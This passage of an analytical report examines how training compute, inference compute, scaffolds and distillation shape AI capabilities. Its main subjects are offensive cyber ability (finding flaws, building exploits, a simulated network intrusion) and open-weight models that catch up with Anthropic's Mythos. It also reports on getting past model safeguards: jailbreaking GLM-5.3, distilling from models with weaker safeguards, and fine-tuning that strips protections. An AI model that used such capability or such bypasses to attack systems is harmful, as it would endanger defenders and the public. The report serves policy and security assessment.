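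DeepSeek's early failures also suggest that reinforcement learning works only on a model that is good enough to begin with. It brought no meaningful improvement on AIME when DeepSeek tried it on a 7-billion-parameter model and on a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves. DeepSeek saw large gains only after it moved to models of 32 billion parameters and more. But the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-Math did improve, probably because Alibaba had already trained it heavily on mathematics.

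DeepSeek warns that fine-tuning a public model may also weaken its built-in protections. So a developer who publishes weights gives later users the product of an expensive training run but cannot make them keep the safeguards.

### Spending compute when the model runs

A finished model can do better with more inference compute, which lets it reason for longer before it answers or try a task many times. It can also do better inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, splits up its work and checks its results.

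On 366 problems from maths competitions held in 2024, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem and solved 61.8%. GPT-4o wrote an average of 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. R1's reasoning was longer on harder problems, rising from fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple ones to more than 18,000 on the hardest.

The extra tokens helped because DeepSeek had trained R1 to use them. When DeepSeek had GPT-4o answer each AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer, its score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. A model that rarely checks its own work tends to repeat the same mistake across separate attempts. For R1, taking the most common answer raised the score from 79.8% to 86.7%.

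R1 found the right answer at least once in 64 attempts on 90% of the problems. This figure matters when correct attempts can be identified automatically. Attackers can often do this, because an attempt to break into a computer either gets in or it doesn't. A model that succeeds once in a hundred independent tries would have a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 tries, and a 95% chance in 300. Real attempts are not independent, however. If R1 had had the same 79.8% chance on every problem, it would almost certainly have solved them all within 64 attempts. Instead, it failed all 64 attempts on a tenth of them, and more attempts of the same kind might not have helped.

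*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a model that samples repeatedly or reasons for longer may need only 10^24 FLOP of training to reach a capability that takes 10^26 in a model that answers in one pass. These figures are illustrative, not measured. DeepSeek's results suggest that the saving in training compute varies by model, because the same 64 attempts added four points for GPT-4o and seven for R1.

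Still, it is possible to work out when such a trade would be worthwhile. Take a model like A.X K2, with 33 billion active parameters, and suppose that a hundred attempts of 100,000 tokens each did make up for the missing training. Each task would then use ten million tokens:

2 × (33 × 10^9) × 10^7 ≈ 6.6 × 10^17 FLOP

The nearly 10^26 FLOP saved in training would be enough to run about 150 million such tasks. A company with a billion users would soon use more compute than it saved, so it has good reason to train the better model. A criminal group or an intelligence agency that wants a few thousand successful attacks would use almost none by comparison. Inference compute is therefore a weak limit on dangerous uses, as long as the model can do the task at all.

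The harder limit is whether the model can do the task at all. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts at the simulated network attack that Mythos completed, but ten attempts are too few to tell whether it would succeed once in a hundred tries or never. If it would succeed once in a hundred, a patient attacker could get the same result without Mythos. The attacker would also need enough time, since defenders may notice the failed attempts before one succeeds.

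### Whether compute still matters

Ansari concludes from trends like these that "training compute determines capability" is false at the frontier. This is right if "training compute" means the compute that one developer has spent on one model. A regulator who looked only at the FLOP that Applied Compute added to K3 would badly underestimate the agent's capability, and the legal thresholds now in use ignore inference compute.

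Compute still matters, because these models depended on earlier large training runs. Applied Compute's agent took roughly 10^25 FLOP to train, nearly all of it used by Moonshot. The distilled Qwen model relied on pre-training by both Alibaba and DeepSeek. Any number of later developers can use the results of such runs, so each needs very little compute of its own.

Distillation alone tends to bring a student model close to its teacher, but a developer that wants to surpass the teacher needs better data or more training of its own. All of R1's students scored below R1 on all four tests in the table. DeepSeek thinks reinforcement learning would improve the students substantially, but that advances beyond human intelligence may need stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. New methods also tend to come from the labs with the most chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*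 points out that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. A lab that wants to be first to reach a dangerous capability therefore probably still needs a great deal of compute.

A lab that is content to be second needs a leading model's weights or answers, plus a decent model of its own. How long it has to wait depends partly on what the leading lab releases. Anthropic has published no weights, and it reported in September that it had seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which were not on general sale. Zhipu tried to copy hacking skills from Claude Fable, the strongest Claude model on general sale, but gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to another American lab's leading model, whose safeguards it judged weaker, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. Moonshot faces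 a separate accusation of distilling Fable.

Restricting access to Mythos kept its answers from most would-be copiers, but they could still learn general skills from the other models Anthropic sells. Opus 5, from Anthropic's cheaper line, scored higher than Mythos Preview on the company's general index. A copier could use a model like Opus 5 to teach its own model reasoning and programming, but would then have to provide the practice at attacking software on its own.

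## Which dangerous tasks small models can already do

How much a copier still has to add depends on the task. Models with a few billion active parameters can already do some of the work that made Mythos alarming, but other parts were beyond nearly every model on sale in spring 2026. People often treat a small model's success at one step of an attack as success at the whole attack.

To break into a computer through an unknown flaw, an attacker must search a large body of code for suspicious places, recognise a flaw in one of them, confirm that it is real, write a program that exploits it, and get that program past the target's defences. A model that recognises a flaw in a page of code someone selected for it has done only one of these steps. Anthropic restricted Mythos because it could do nearly all of them unaided. Security researchers call finding a flaw vulnerability discovery and building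 a working attack from it exploit development. The evidence about small models is very different for these two tasks.

### AISLE's test of the showcased flaws

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Stanislav Fort published *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, which tested whether much smaller models could find the same software flaws as Mythos. Fort is chief scientist at AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing such flaws. The test began with Anthropic's most prominent example, a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that gives an attacker on the network full control of some servers. Fort gave eight models only the faulty function and a note on where its input comes from, then asked whether the function had security problems. Each model got one question and no tools, and all eight found the flaw.

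The smallest was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, which has 3.6 billion active parameters and took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Estimates of Mythos's training compute are roughly 1,700 to 3,300 times higher.

The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder, because it depends on how arithmetic behaves when numbers grow too large to store. One model explained it fully and another partly. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw critical, called the OpenBSD code robust.

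Two days later Fort added a check that a reader had suggested. The reader had shown GPT-OSS-20b the *repaired* FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort ran six of the models on the repaired code three times each, and only 6 of the 18 answers were right.

| Model | Active parameters | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Called the repaired code safe | Explained the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
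| GPT-OSS-20b | 3.6 billion | Yes | 0 of 3 | No |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 5.1 billion | Yes | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | Yes | 0 of 1 | No |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | Yes | 2 of 3 | No |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | Yes | 0 of 3 | Partly |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | Yes | 0 of 3 | No |
| Codestral 2508 | Not stated | Yes | 1 of 3 | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Not stated | Yes | Not tested | No |

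These false alarms make the eight-out-of-eight result much less impressive, because a model that calls nearly everything vulnerable can catch every flaw. Suppose a program has 35,000 files, 100 of which contain a serious flaw, and a model catches all 100 but also wrongly flags one in ten of the rest. It would produce about 3,500 false alarms, and 97% of its reports would be wrong. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that a cheap model that is often wrong can raise the total cost, because somebody has to check what it reports.

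Fort answered that the software around the model has to catch such errors, and tried to show this in *System Over Model*, published a week after the first test. It describes a deliberately simple scanner that gives a model every file in a program. The model writes a short security briefing on each file, looks for flaws, and then reviews each suspected flaw several times, and can search the rest of the code while doing so. When given the whole 1,653-line FreeBSD file instead of one function, GPT-OSS-20b found the flaw in two of three runs. It also recognized that the repaired version no longer had the flaw in all three runs, after failing to do so every time before.

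Fort then ran the scanner on the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 7.5 million lines, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano. Hundreds of suspected flaws remained after the model reviewed its own findings. AISLE examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones with help from stronger coding assistants and found that several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one and began to fix it. Another was a memory error about 26 years old, and the FreeBSD security team was still assessing its severity. The follow-up's scans and tests cost under $100 in total.

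This is better evidence than the first test, since nobody told the model where to look. But OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-5.4 nano or how it was trained, so the kernel scan doesn't show how little training compute is enough. Fort tried the small open-weight models only on single files. The scanner reliably caught only a handful of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's commercial system had found, and there were some that no model caught.

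### AISLE's argument and the objections to it

Fort concludes that the advantage in AI security lies in "the system, not the model", arguing that small models can do much of the analysis when given the right code, which good software can supply. Small models are also cheap enough to read all the code, which makes up for their weaker reasoning. And defenders need to find and repair flaws much more often than they need working attacks.

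Critics objected that the models had help. Fort's prompt for the OpenBSD flaw mentioned the kind of arithmetic that causes it, which gave away much of the answer. *Needles and haystacks* (2026), from Semgrep, another company that sells code scanners, compares this to taking the needle out of the haystack before the search begins. Fort concedes that the scores are an upper bound on what the models would do in an unaided scan. But he replies that a well-built scanner narrows the search in the same way, and that Anthropic's set-up had Claude rank files by how promising they looked.

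Semgrep tested how much the selection mattered. It gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability. In 80 attempts, no model fully described either flaw. Only three attempts put the right function first and explained part of what was wrong with it. When given only the faulty FreeBSD function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each recognised the problem in all eight attempts.

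The difference between Semgrep's failures and AISLE's successes seems to come mostly from the scaffold. In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Vidoc Security used the same two leading models but had each one divide the file into sections, then sent a separate agent to examine each section. Each model found the FreeBSD flaw in all three of its runs. Semgrep also reports that narrowing the search first works consistently better than giving the model a whole file. So Fort is right that software can select which code to examine, at least for this flaw.

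None of these tests showed a small model finding the OpenBSD flaw without a hint. In Vidoc Security's test, Opus 4.6 found it every time and GPT-5.4 never did. Fort's follow-up gives no result for it.

Two flaws are a tiny sample, but AISLE later built a larger one. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten cheap models could find 95 real flaws that AISLE's system had already discovered. For each flaw, the models got the files that contained it, usually about 900 lines, but no description of it. After four passes, the best model had found 65 flaws and GPT-OSS-20b had found 40. Results depended heavily on the programming language. The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript but only 31% of those in C, the language of most operating systems. AISLE chose the flaws from its own discoveries. It also tested no leading model, so the benchmark doesn't show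 how far behind the cheap models were.

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) provides that comparison. It tested 24 combinations of model and software on a real commercial program whose flaws were not yet public, so the models were less likely to have memorised them. The table gives the average number of confirmed security flaws per run for five of the models.

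| Model | Confirmed flaws per run | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 121 | $0.87 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 96 | $0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 | $0.87 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5 | $1.34 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21 | $0.01 |

A model with 27 billion parameters did as well as OpenAI's much more expensive one, and over four times as well as another open model of about the same size. Galea Curmi and Wilde also found that better instructions and a map of how the program's functions connect roughly doubled Gemma's count, from 13 to 25.5, but did not change GPT-5.5's. Good scaffolding can therefore make up for some of a weak model's limitations. The program was written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, which may have made it easier for the small models than an operating system would have been. Mythos was not among the 24 models tested.

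In August, Semgrep tested Mythos on one class of flaw, missing checks on whether a user may see a given record. According to Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026), Mythos found 20 of 144 known flaws and came 15th out of 17, behind the open-weight GLM 5.2. But Mythos ran only inside Anthropic's own scanning product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and Semgrep scored it by a different method. Semgrep also found that changing the scaffold alone moved one OpenAI model's detection rate by a factor of 6.5. These results are better evidence for Fort's view of scaffolds than for any ranking of models.

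Most of Fort's argument about finding software flaws holds up. Small models find many real flaws when good software directs them, though they do worse on the C code that runs critical systems. Fort's remaining premise, that defenders rarely need working attacks, is reasonable as business advice, but it doesn't settle whether small models are dangerous, because attackers do need working attacks.

### From a flaw to a working attack

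In the first test, Fort told seven of the models which protections the FreeBSD system lacked and asked how someone might exploit the flaw, but did not have them build an exploit. All gave sensible outlines. Fort then described a practical obstacle that Mythos had overcome. None of the models thought of Mythos's solution, and several proposed others that AISLE never tested. Fort grants that this creative engineering sets Mythos apart, but expects the gap to narrow once small models have tools and can test their ideas.

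Small models with tools can trigger some known software flaws. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, ran Qwen models of 4 to 35 billion parameters on a single graphics card. Each model got a program's source code and a description of a known flaw, and had up to two hours to produce an input that crashed the faulty version but not the repaired one. Across ten tasks with three runs each, the smallest model succeeded in 14 of 30 runs and the newest 27-billion-parameter model in 21.

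Alibaba would have needed about 10^24 FLOP for the smallest of these models if it trained it on 40 trillion tokens, which is a generous assumption:

6 × (4 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^13) ≈ 10^24 FLOP

García-Carrasco and colleagues also looked at why runs failed. In almost every run they examined, the model named the right function and correctly explained what was wrong. The failures came afterwards, when it had to turn that explanation into an input that worked. This fits AISLE's results, where small models also did well at understanding flaws.

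Causing a crash is still far from controlling a machine. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on a scale of 16 abilities, from reaching the faulty line of code to running any program the attacker chooses. The test used 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, with all its normal defences on, and the models were given the fix for each flaw as a guide. Eight leading models then on public sale could usually reach the faulty code and often cause a crash. None of them reached the top of the scale in the main test, though GPT-5.5 did so once with OpenAI's own coding tool. Mythos Preview, which was not one of the eight, reached the top on 18 of the 41 flaws.

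The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 was much smaller on *ExploitGym* (2026), which covers 898 flaws in various programs. Mythos Preview turned 157 of them into working attacks, GPT-5.5 120 and Claude Opus 4.6 only 15. Epoch AI notes that this benchmark switches off the standard defences. The two benchmarks use different software, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of Mythos's lead over GPT-5.5 came from getting past defences.

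The eight public models Lee and Brumley tested were among the best of their day, and a model like GPT-OSS-20b would presumably have done worse. None of these results suggests that a model with a few billion active parameters can build a full attack on a modern browser. But the best models have closed the gap quickly, as Claude Opus 5's results on ExploitBench showed. Government testers have also examined whether any model can carry out a whole operation against a network.

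### How much of an advance Mythos was

In its June review, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos had a seven-month lead, mainly in exploit development. The estimate comes from an index of about fifteen security benchmarks and has a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead on the same index.

The review also explains why some people had thought the two models were equal. Several early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos that was close to GPT-5.5. Others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, which left little room for a real difference to show.

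Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws made public across 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but could not tell how much of the rise was due to the model. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use through Project Glasswing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent that much on running them.

The sceptics' best evidence comes from the file-transfer program curl. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners, and Mythos found one more minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. But curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, which makes it an unusual place to look for new flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos as highly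 as elite human researchers.

Epoch AI thinks Mythos is better at discovery mainly because it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious. Mythos can often check a suspected flaw by building the attack, so its skill at exploitation also improves discovery by helping it tell real flaws from false alarms, which is where AISLE's small models were weakest. A defender can have people or stronger models check a small model's reports, as AISLE did. A well-funded attacker can do the same, but an amateur with a graphics card probably can't tell which of several hundred reports to pursue.

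### Harms that never needed a large model

Outside hacking, some harmful uses of AI need so little compute that rules about large training runs barely affect them. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a position paper by a RAND researcher, estimates the compute needed for four campaigns modelled on real ones: fraudulent emails to a company's staff, political messages from a network of fake accounts, phone fraud with cloned voices, and fake nude images for blackmail. Puri measured the compute needed to generate each kind of text, image or recording on a V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, and multiplied it by the size of the campaign. All the models had fewer than 30 billion parameters.

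Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, exceeded the upper estimate for every campaign. Puri had already raised those upper estimates tenfold to allow for work that the simulation left out. The political campaign shows why the numbers are so low. It consists of at most 100,000 posts of 100 tokens, so with a model of 30 billion parameters, writing them takes:

2 × (30 × 10^9) × 10^7 ≈ 6 × 10^17 FLOP

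A single H100 at 40% utilisation could do that in about 25 minutes.

These figures are for running models. Training them takes much more compute, but still little by current standards. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and many such models are free to download. Puri also found, using data that seem to end in spring 2025, that the model size needed for a fixed score on a set of general benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year.

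Puri acknowledges that it is less certain whether such models are *good* enough. The paper cites a study in which models as small as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group, and others in which people recognised fake faces and fake voices only about 60% of the time. These tasks are again single steps in a larger operation. In the email simulation, the criminals have already taken over company accounts, and the political campaign on which Puri based the estimate needed 13,000 fake accounts to post from.

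The original email fraud took place in 2015 and cost the company about $46 million. The criminals did it without a language model, so a lack of compute evidently wasn't holding them back. A small model mostly saves such criminals labour. Puri's estimates don't measure how many more frauds that makes possible, but they do show that limiting access to chips would not prevent these frauds.

Biology is more worrying, because the possible harm is so much greater. A specialised model that learns from DNA or protein sequences doesn't have to learn law, cooking or French, so it can be strong in its field after a fairly small training run. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released with open weights in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. At one token per letter, that comes to:

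6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Training one of the largest biological models of its time took some 230 to 450 times less compute than Mythos is estimated to have taken. Running such models can take even less. Puri estimates that predicting the structures of 559 proteins with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, takes between 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP, about as much as writing the political posts.

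As with general models, the danger depends heavily on the training data, and Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Puri points out that someone also has to turn a design into a physical product in a laboratory, which takes materials, equipment and skill that no model supplies. Pilz and colleagues warn that a cure may be hard to find, and Puri adds that a vaccine would also have to reach a whole population.

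## Whether a model like Mythos has been matched elsewhere

Models with a few billion active parameters can't yet build attacks the way Mythos Preview does, but larger models caught up with it within months. By mid-July 2026 OpenAI had a model about as good at building attacks, and in August the Chinese company Zhipu had one nearly as good. Neither shows much about what a small budget can do, because OpenAI has more chips than Anthropic and Zhipu drew on American models. Anyone who says that Mythos has been matched should specify the task, how much later the other model came and whose help its developer had.

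Anthropic says that when it announced Mythos Preview, no public benchmark for exploit development was hard enough to measure what the model could do. Nobody could properly test whether another model matched it until ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared a few weeks later. OpenAI compared its GPT-5.6 Sol with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, and the security company Penligent reports scores of 74.2% for Mythos Preview, 73.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 78% for Anthropic's later Mythos 5. These scores include credit for partial progress, so they are much higher than the share of flaws that a model turns into complete attacks. OpenAI also says its model used about a third as many output tokens as Mythos Preview. A rival with comparable resources therefore needed about three months to match Mythos Preview at this one task, and it put its model on general sale.

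### An attack on a simulated company network

Building an exploit is only part of an attack. The Last Ones, a 32-step test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers a whole operation inside a company network. The model starts with a foothold in the network and must follow a chain of steps that AISI's experts designed, across about 20 machines on four subnetworks. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A model gets up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

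Mythos Preview finished the test in three of its ten attempts. AISI says that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began in 2023. By August, four closed models on public sale had finished the test, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts.

The simulated network is easier to attack than a real one because nobody is defending it, it runs no defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. It also has a route to the end, which a real network may not have. A model that finishes can probably take over the network of a small, badly defended company once somebody gets it inside, but we can't tell from the result how it would do against a bank.

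### Open-weight models trail by four to seven months

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, measured how far two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, lagged behind closed models on cyber tasks. For each, AISI looked for the earlier closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between the two releases.

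It first used 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to others that need a decade of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The lag was longer on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so its average was about the same as that of Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking.

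AISI concludes that the best open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months. In its unpublished tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. The newer range is based on only two models, and AISI gives less weight to the results on simulated networks because it has far fewer of them than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the open models to perform their best, so it may have underrated them slightly. Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months, which came from different tests, also falls within the 4-to-7-month range.

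A lag measured this way shows how long it took to match earlier models. GLM-5.2 came out in June and matched models from February or earlier, before the April jump. If leading models suddenly improve faster, the lag in months can shrink while the difference in ability at a given time grows. AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would reproduce what Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had done.

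The followers were also cheaper to run. At list prices, a full 100-million-token attempt at the network test cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28. List prices are only a rough guide to compute because they include the seller's margin or discount. But they are what an attacker pays, unless it runs the downloaded weights on chips it already has, which can cost less.

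### Kimi K3 in general tests and in hacking tests

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI launched on 16 July, was a harder test of the lag. By general measures, this open-weight model of almost three trillion parameters, which Applied Compute later adapted, had nearly caught up with the best American models. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested its hacking ability. The table sets their results, as reported by CAISI (2026), beside two general measures. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* quotes the first, an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The second, a test of command-line work, comes from Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*.

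| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 51.1 | 57.1 | 59.9 (Claude Fable 5), 58.9 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.7% | 88.3% | 88.0% (Claude Fable 5), 88.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, attempts finished | Not stated | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 |
| ExploitBench, full code execution | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

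The highest level on ExploitBench's scale is full code execution, which means the attacker can run any program on the target. K3 never reached it, but earned 32% of the available credit for partial progress, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2.

The assessment was preliminary. The testers ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They switched off the American models' safeguards to measure those models' full ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

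K3's single success on The Last Ones may matter more to an attacker than its average, because an attacker who can try again cares about the cost per success. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists prices per million tokens of $0.30 for stored input that the model rereads, $3 for new input and $15 for output. If 90% of an attempt's 100 million tokens were stored input, 9% new input and 1% output, the attempt would cost about $70. At one success in ten attempts, each success would cost about $700, for a job that takes an expert 20 hours. The success rate is very uncertain after only ten attempts, and on a real network nine noisy failures might give the attacker away.

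K3's zero on ExploitBench doesn't mean it can't write exploits, because the benchmark's target, Chrome's JavaScript engine, is exceptionally well defended. Moonshot also ran its own suite of 36 tasks, each requiring a complete working exploit. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, a summary of the technical report, says K3 solved 14 of them and GLM-5.2 solved 8. Ten of K3's 14 were attacks on ordinary programs, and it solved a quarter of the tasks that targeted the operating-system kernel. K3 also found 16 previously unknown vulnerabilities in six software projects.

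K3 and Fable 5 may also be less evenly matched in general ability than they appear. Fable 5's safeguards can pass a request to a weaker model. This happened on 35% of the tasks in one of Moonshot's coding tests and on 13 of 80 in another, so those scores may understate Fable 5's ability. K3 was also further behind on the hardest academic questions. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, it scored 43.5% and Fable 5 scored 53.3%. Moonshot itself says that K3 trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

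### K3's training compute

K3 has 104 billion active parameters. If Moonshot pre-trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did *Kimi K2*, then:

6 × (104 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The token count is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. K3 would reach 10^25 FLOP at 16 trillion tokens, and even 40 trillion, a generous figure, would give 2.5 × 10^25. It would need 160 trillion to reach 10^26, and 800 trillion to reach 5 × 10^26, the lower estimate for Mythos. So K3's pre-training probably took between 1 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, about 20 to 100 times less than Mythos is thought to have taken.

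Reinforcement learning comes on top. Neurohive reports that Moonshot created 51 million sandboxes, isolated virtual computers in which the model practises tasks, over the whole of K3's training and evaluation. Suppose each one hosted a single attempt of 100,000 tokens and the model then learned from all of them. Writing a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter and learning from it takes another 6:

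8 × (104 × 10^9) × (5.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4 × 10^24 FLOP

That would be about 40% of the pre-training figure. The length of an attempt is a guess, and Moonshot also trained on tasks that needed no sandbox. But the later stages would have to be many times larger than this to bring K3's training compute close to that of Mythos.

Moonshot also found in its experiments that K3's design and training recipe needed about 2.5 times less compute than K2's to reach the same loss. Kimi K2 came out in July 2025, so this one company's gain over a year was close to the 2.7-fold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. At equal token counts, K3 used 3.25 times K2's pre-training compute. Together, the two factors made K3's training equivalent to training K2 with about eight times the compute. This helps explain why K3 was so much better than K2, but not how it came so close to models that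 probably took far more compute.

### What K3 proves for Huang's claim

At 40% utilisation, 3,200 H100s can do 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Even the largest plausible estimate of K3's training compute would take fewer than 10,000 H100s over the same period. Huang was therefore right that China has enough capacity to train a very strong general model. K3 is better evidence for this than any count of Huawei's shipments, because it is a finished model that anyone can test, but it is weaker evidence that China could train such a model on its own chips.

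In July the White House accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips. According to The Decoder, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the company had access to GB300s, Blackwell-generation chips that American export controls keep from China. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Fable by collecting the model's best answers and training K3 on them.

If the accusation about chips is true, K3 isn't evidence that Chinese chips are good enough. But a run of this size didn't strictly require restricted chips. By ChinaTalk's conversion, about 21,000 H20s could have done 10^25 FLOP in the same 90 days, and Chinese companies had legally bought about 1.5 million of them. According to K3's model card, Moonshot used H20s for several benchmark tests, so it owned or rented at least some. GB300s would have helped more with the experiments beforehand and with reinforcement learning,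 which involves generating enormous amounts of text.

Fortune (2026) reports that Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, had said earlier in the year that the company "didn’t have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had turned to fundamental research and efficiency. The small size of K3's run fits that description. The remark also implies that Moonshot would have used more compute if it could have, as Patel had argued about Chinese labs in general.

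Anthropic counted more than 23 million exchanges between Moonshot and Claude from May to July, which gives the distillation charge some support. Part of that traffic must have come too late to be used for K3, which was on sale by mid-July. According to Neurohive's summary of Moonshot's account, specialised versions of earlier Kimi models wrote the worked examples K3 was trained on. Moonshot could have used both Claude's output and that of its own models.

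The Decoder suggests that K3's weak hacking results fit the accusation. Fable's safeguards block many answers about attacking software, so a copy of Fable would learn its programming skills but not its hacking skills. That inference is reasonable, but a simpler explanation is that a model at about K3's general level can evidently be very poor at building browser exploits without having copied another model. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 55.7 on the Artificial Analysis index, a little below K3, and in Anthropic's own tests on ExploitBench it built only two full attacks, while Mythos 5 built 132.

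K3 therefore supports the part of Huang's claim about the amount of compute. A Chinese company trained a model close to the American frontier in general ability with little compute by the standards of either country. People still dispute whether it could have done so without American chips and American models to learn from.

### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The gap in hacking lasted only a few weeks after the test of K3. Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws. Mythos Preview had scored 83%. In Zhipu's own comparison on ExploitBench, only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better. Zhipu at first gave access only to selected security companies, but it had published the weights by early September.

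Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) then tested the model for Anthropic, reporting the results in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*. In April, Anthropic had predicted that other developers would reproduce Mythos Preview's ability to build complete attacks, and the researchers wrote that "those models have now arrived". Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. The 410 attempts may have been ten at each of ExploitBench's 41 flaws.

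Anthropic has an interest in warning about Chinese open-weight models, but no obvious interest in announcing that a competitor has nearly equalled its most famous product. CAISI had also assessed GLM-5.3 twelve days earlier and ranked it first among open-weight models for hacking. The two models differ most in their safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on.

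GLM-5.2 had stalled at step 11 of AISI's network test only two months earlier, a very short time for general progress to explain the change. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a more likely cause. Zhipu needed more training environments than its developers could write, so it had AI agents build them. For some tasks the agents also wrote the graders that decide whether an attempt earns a reward. Zhipu trusted a grader only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* had argued that a rival lacked training environments more than compute, and Zhipu's experience supports this. Zhipu also had help from the American models it had tried to copy.

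Moonshot followed in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It uses the same pre-trained base as K3 but had much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. The figures come from Moonshot's private test of exploiting real software flaws.

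| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

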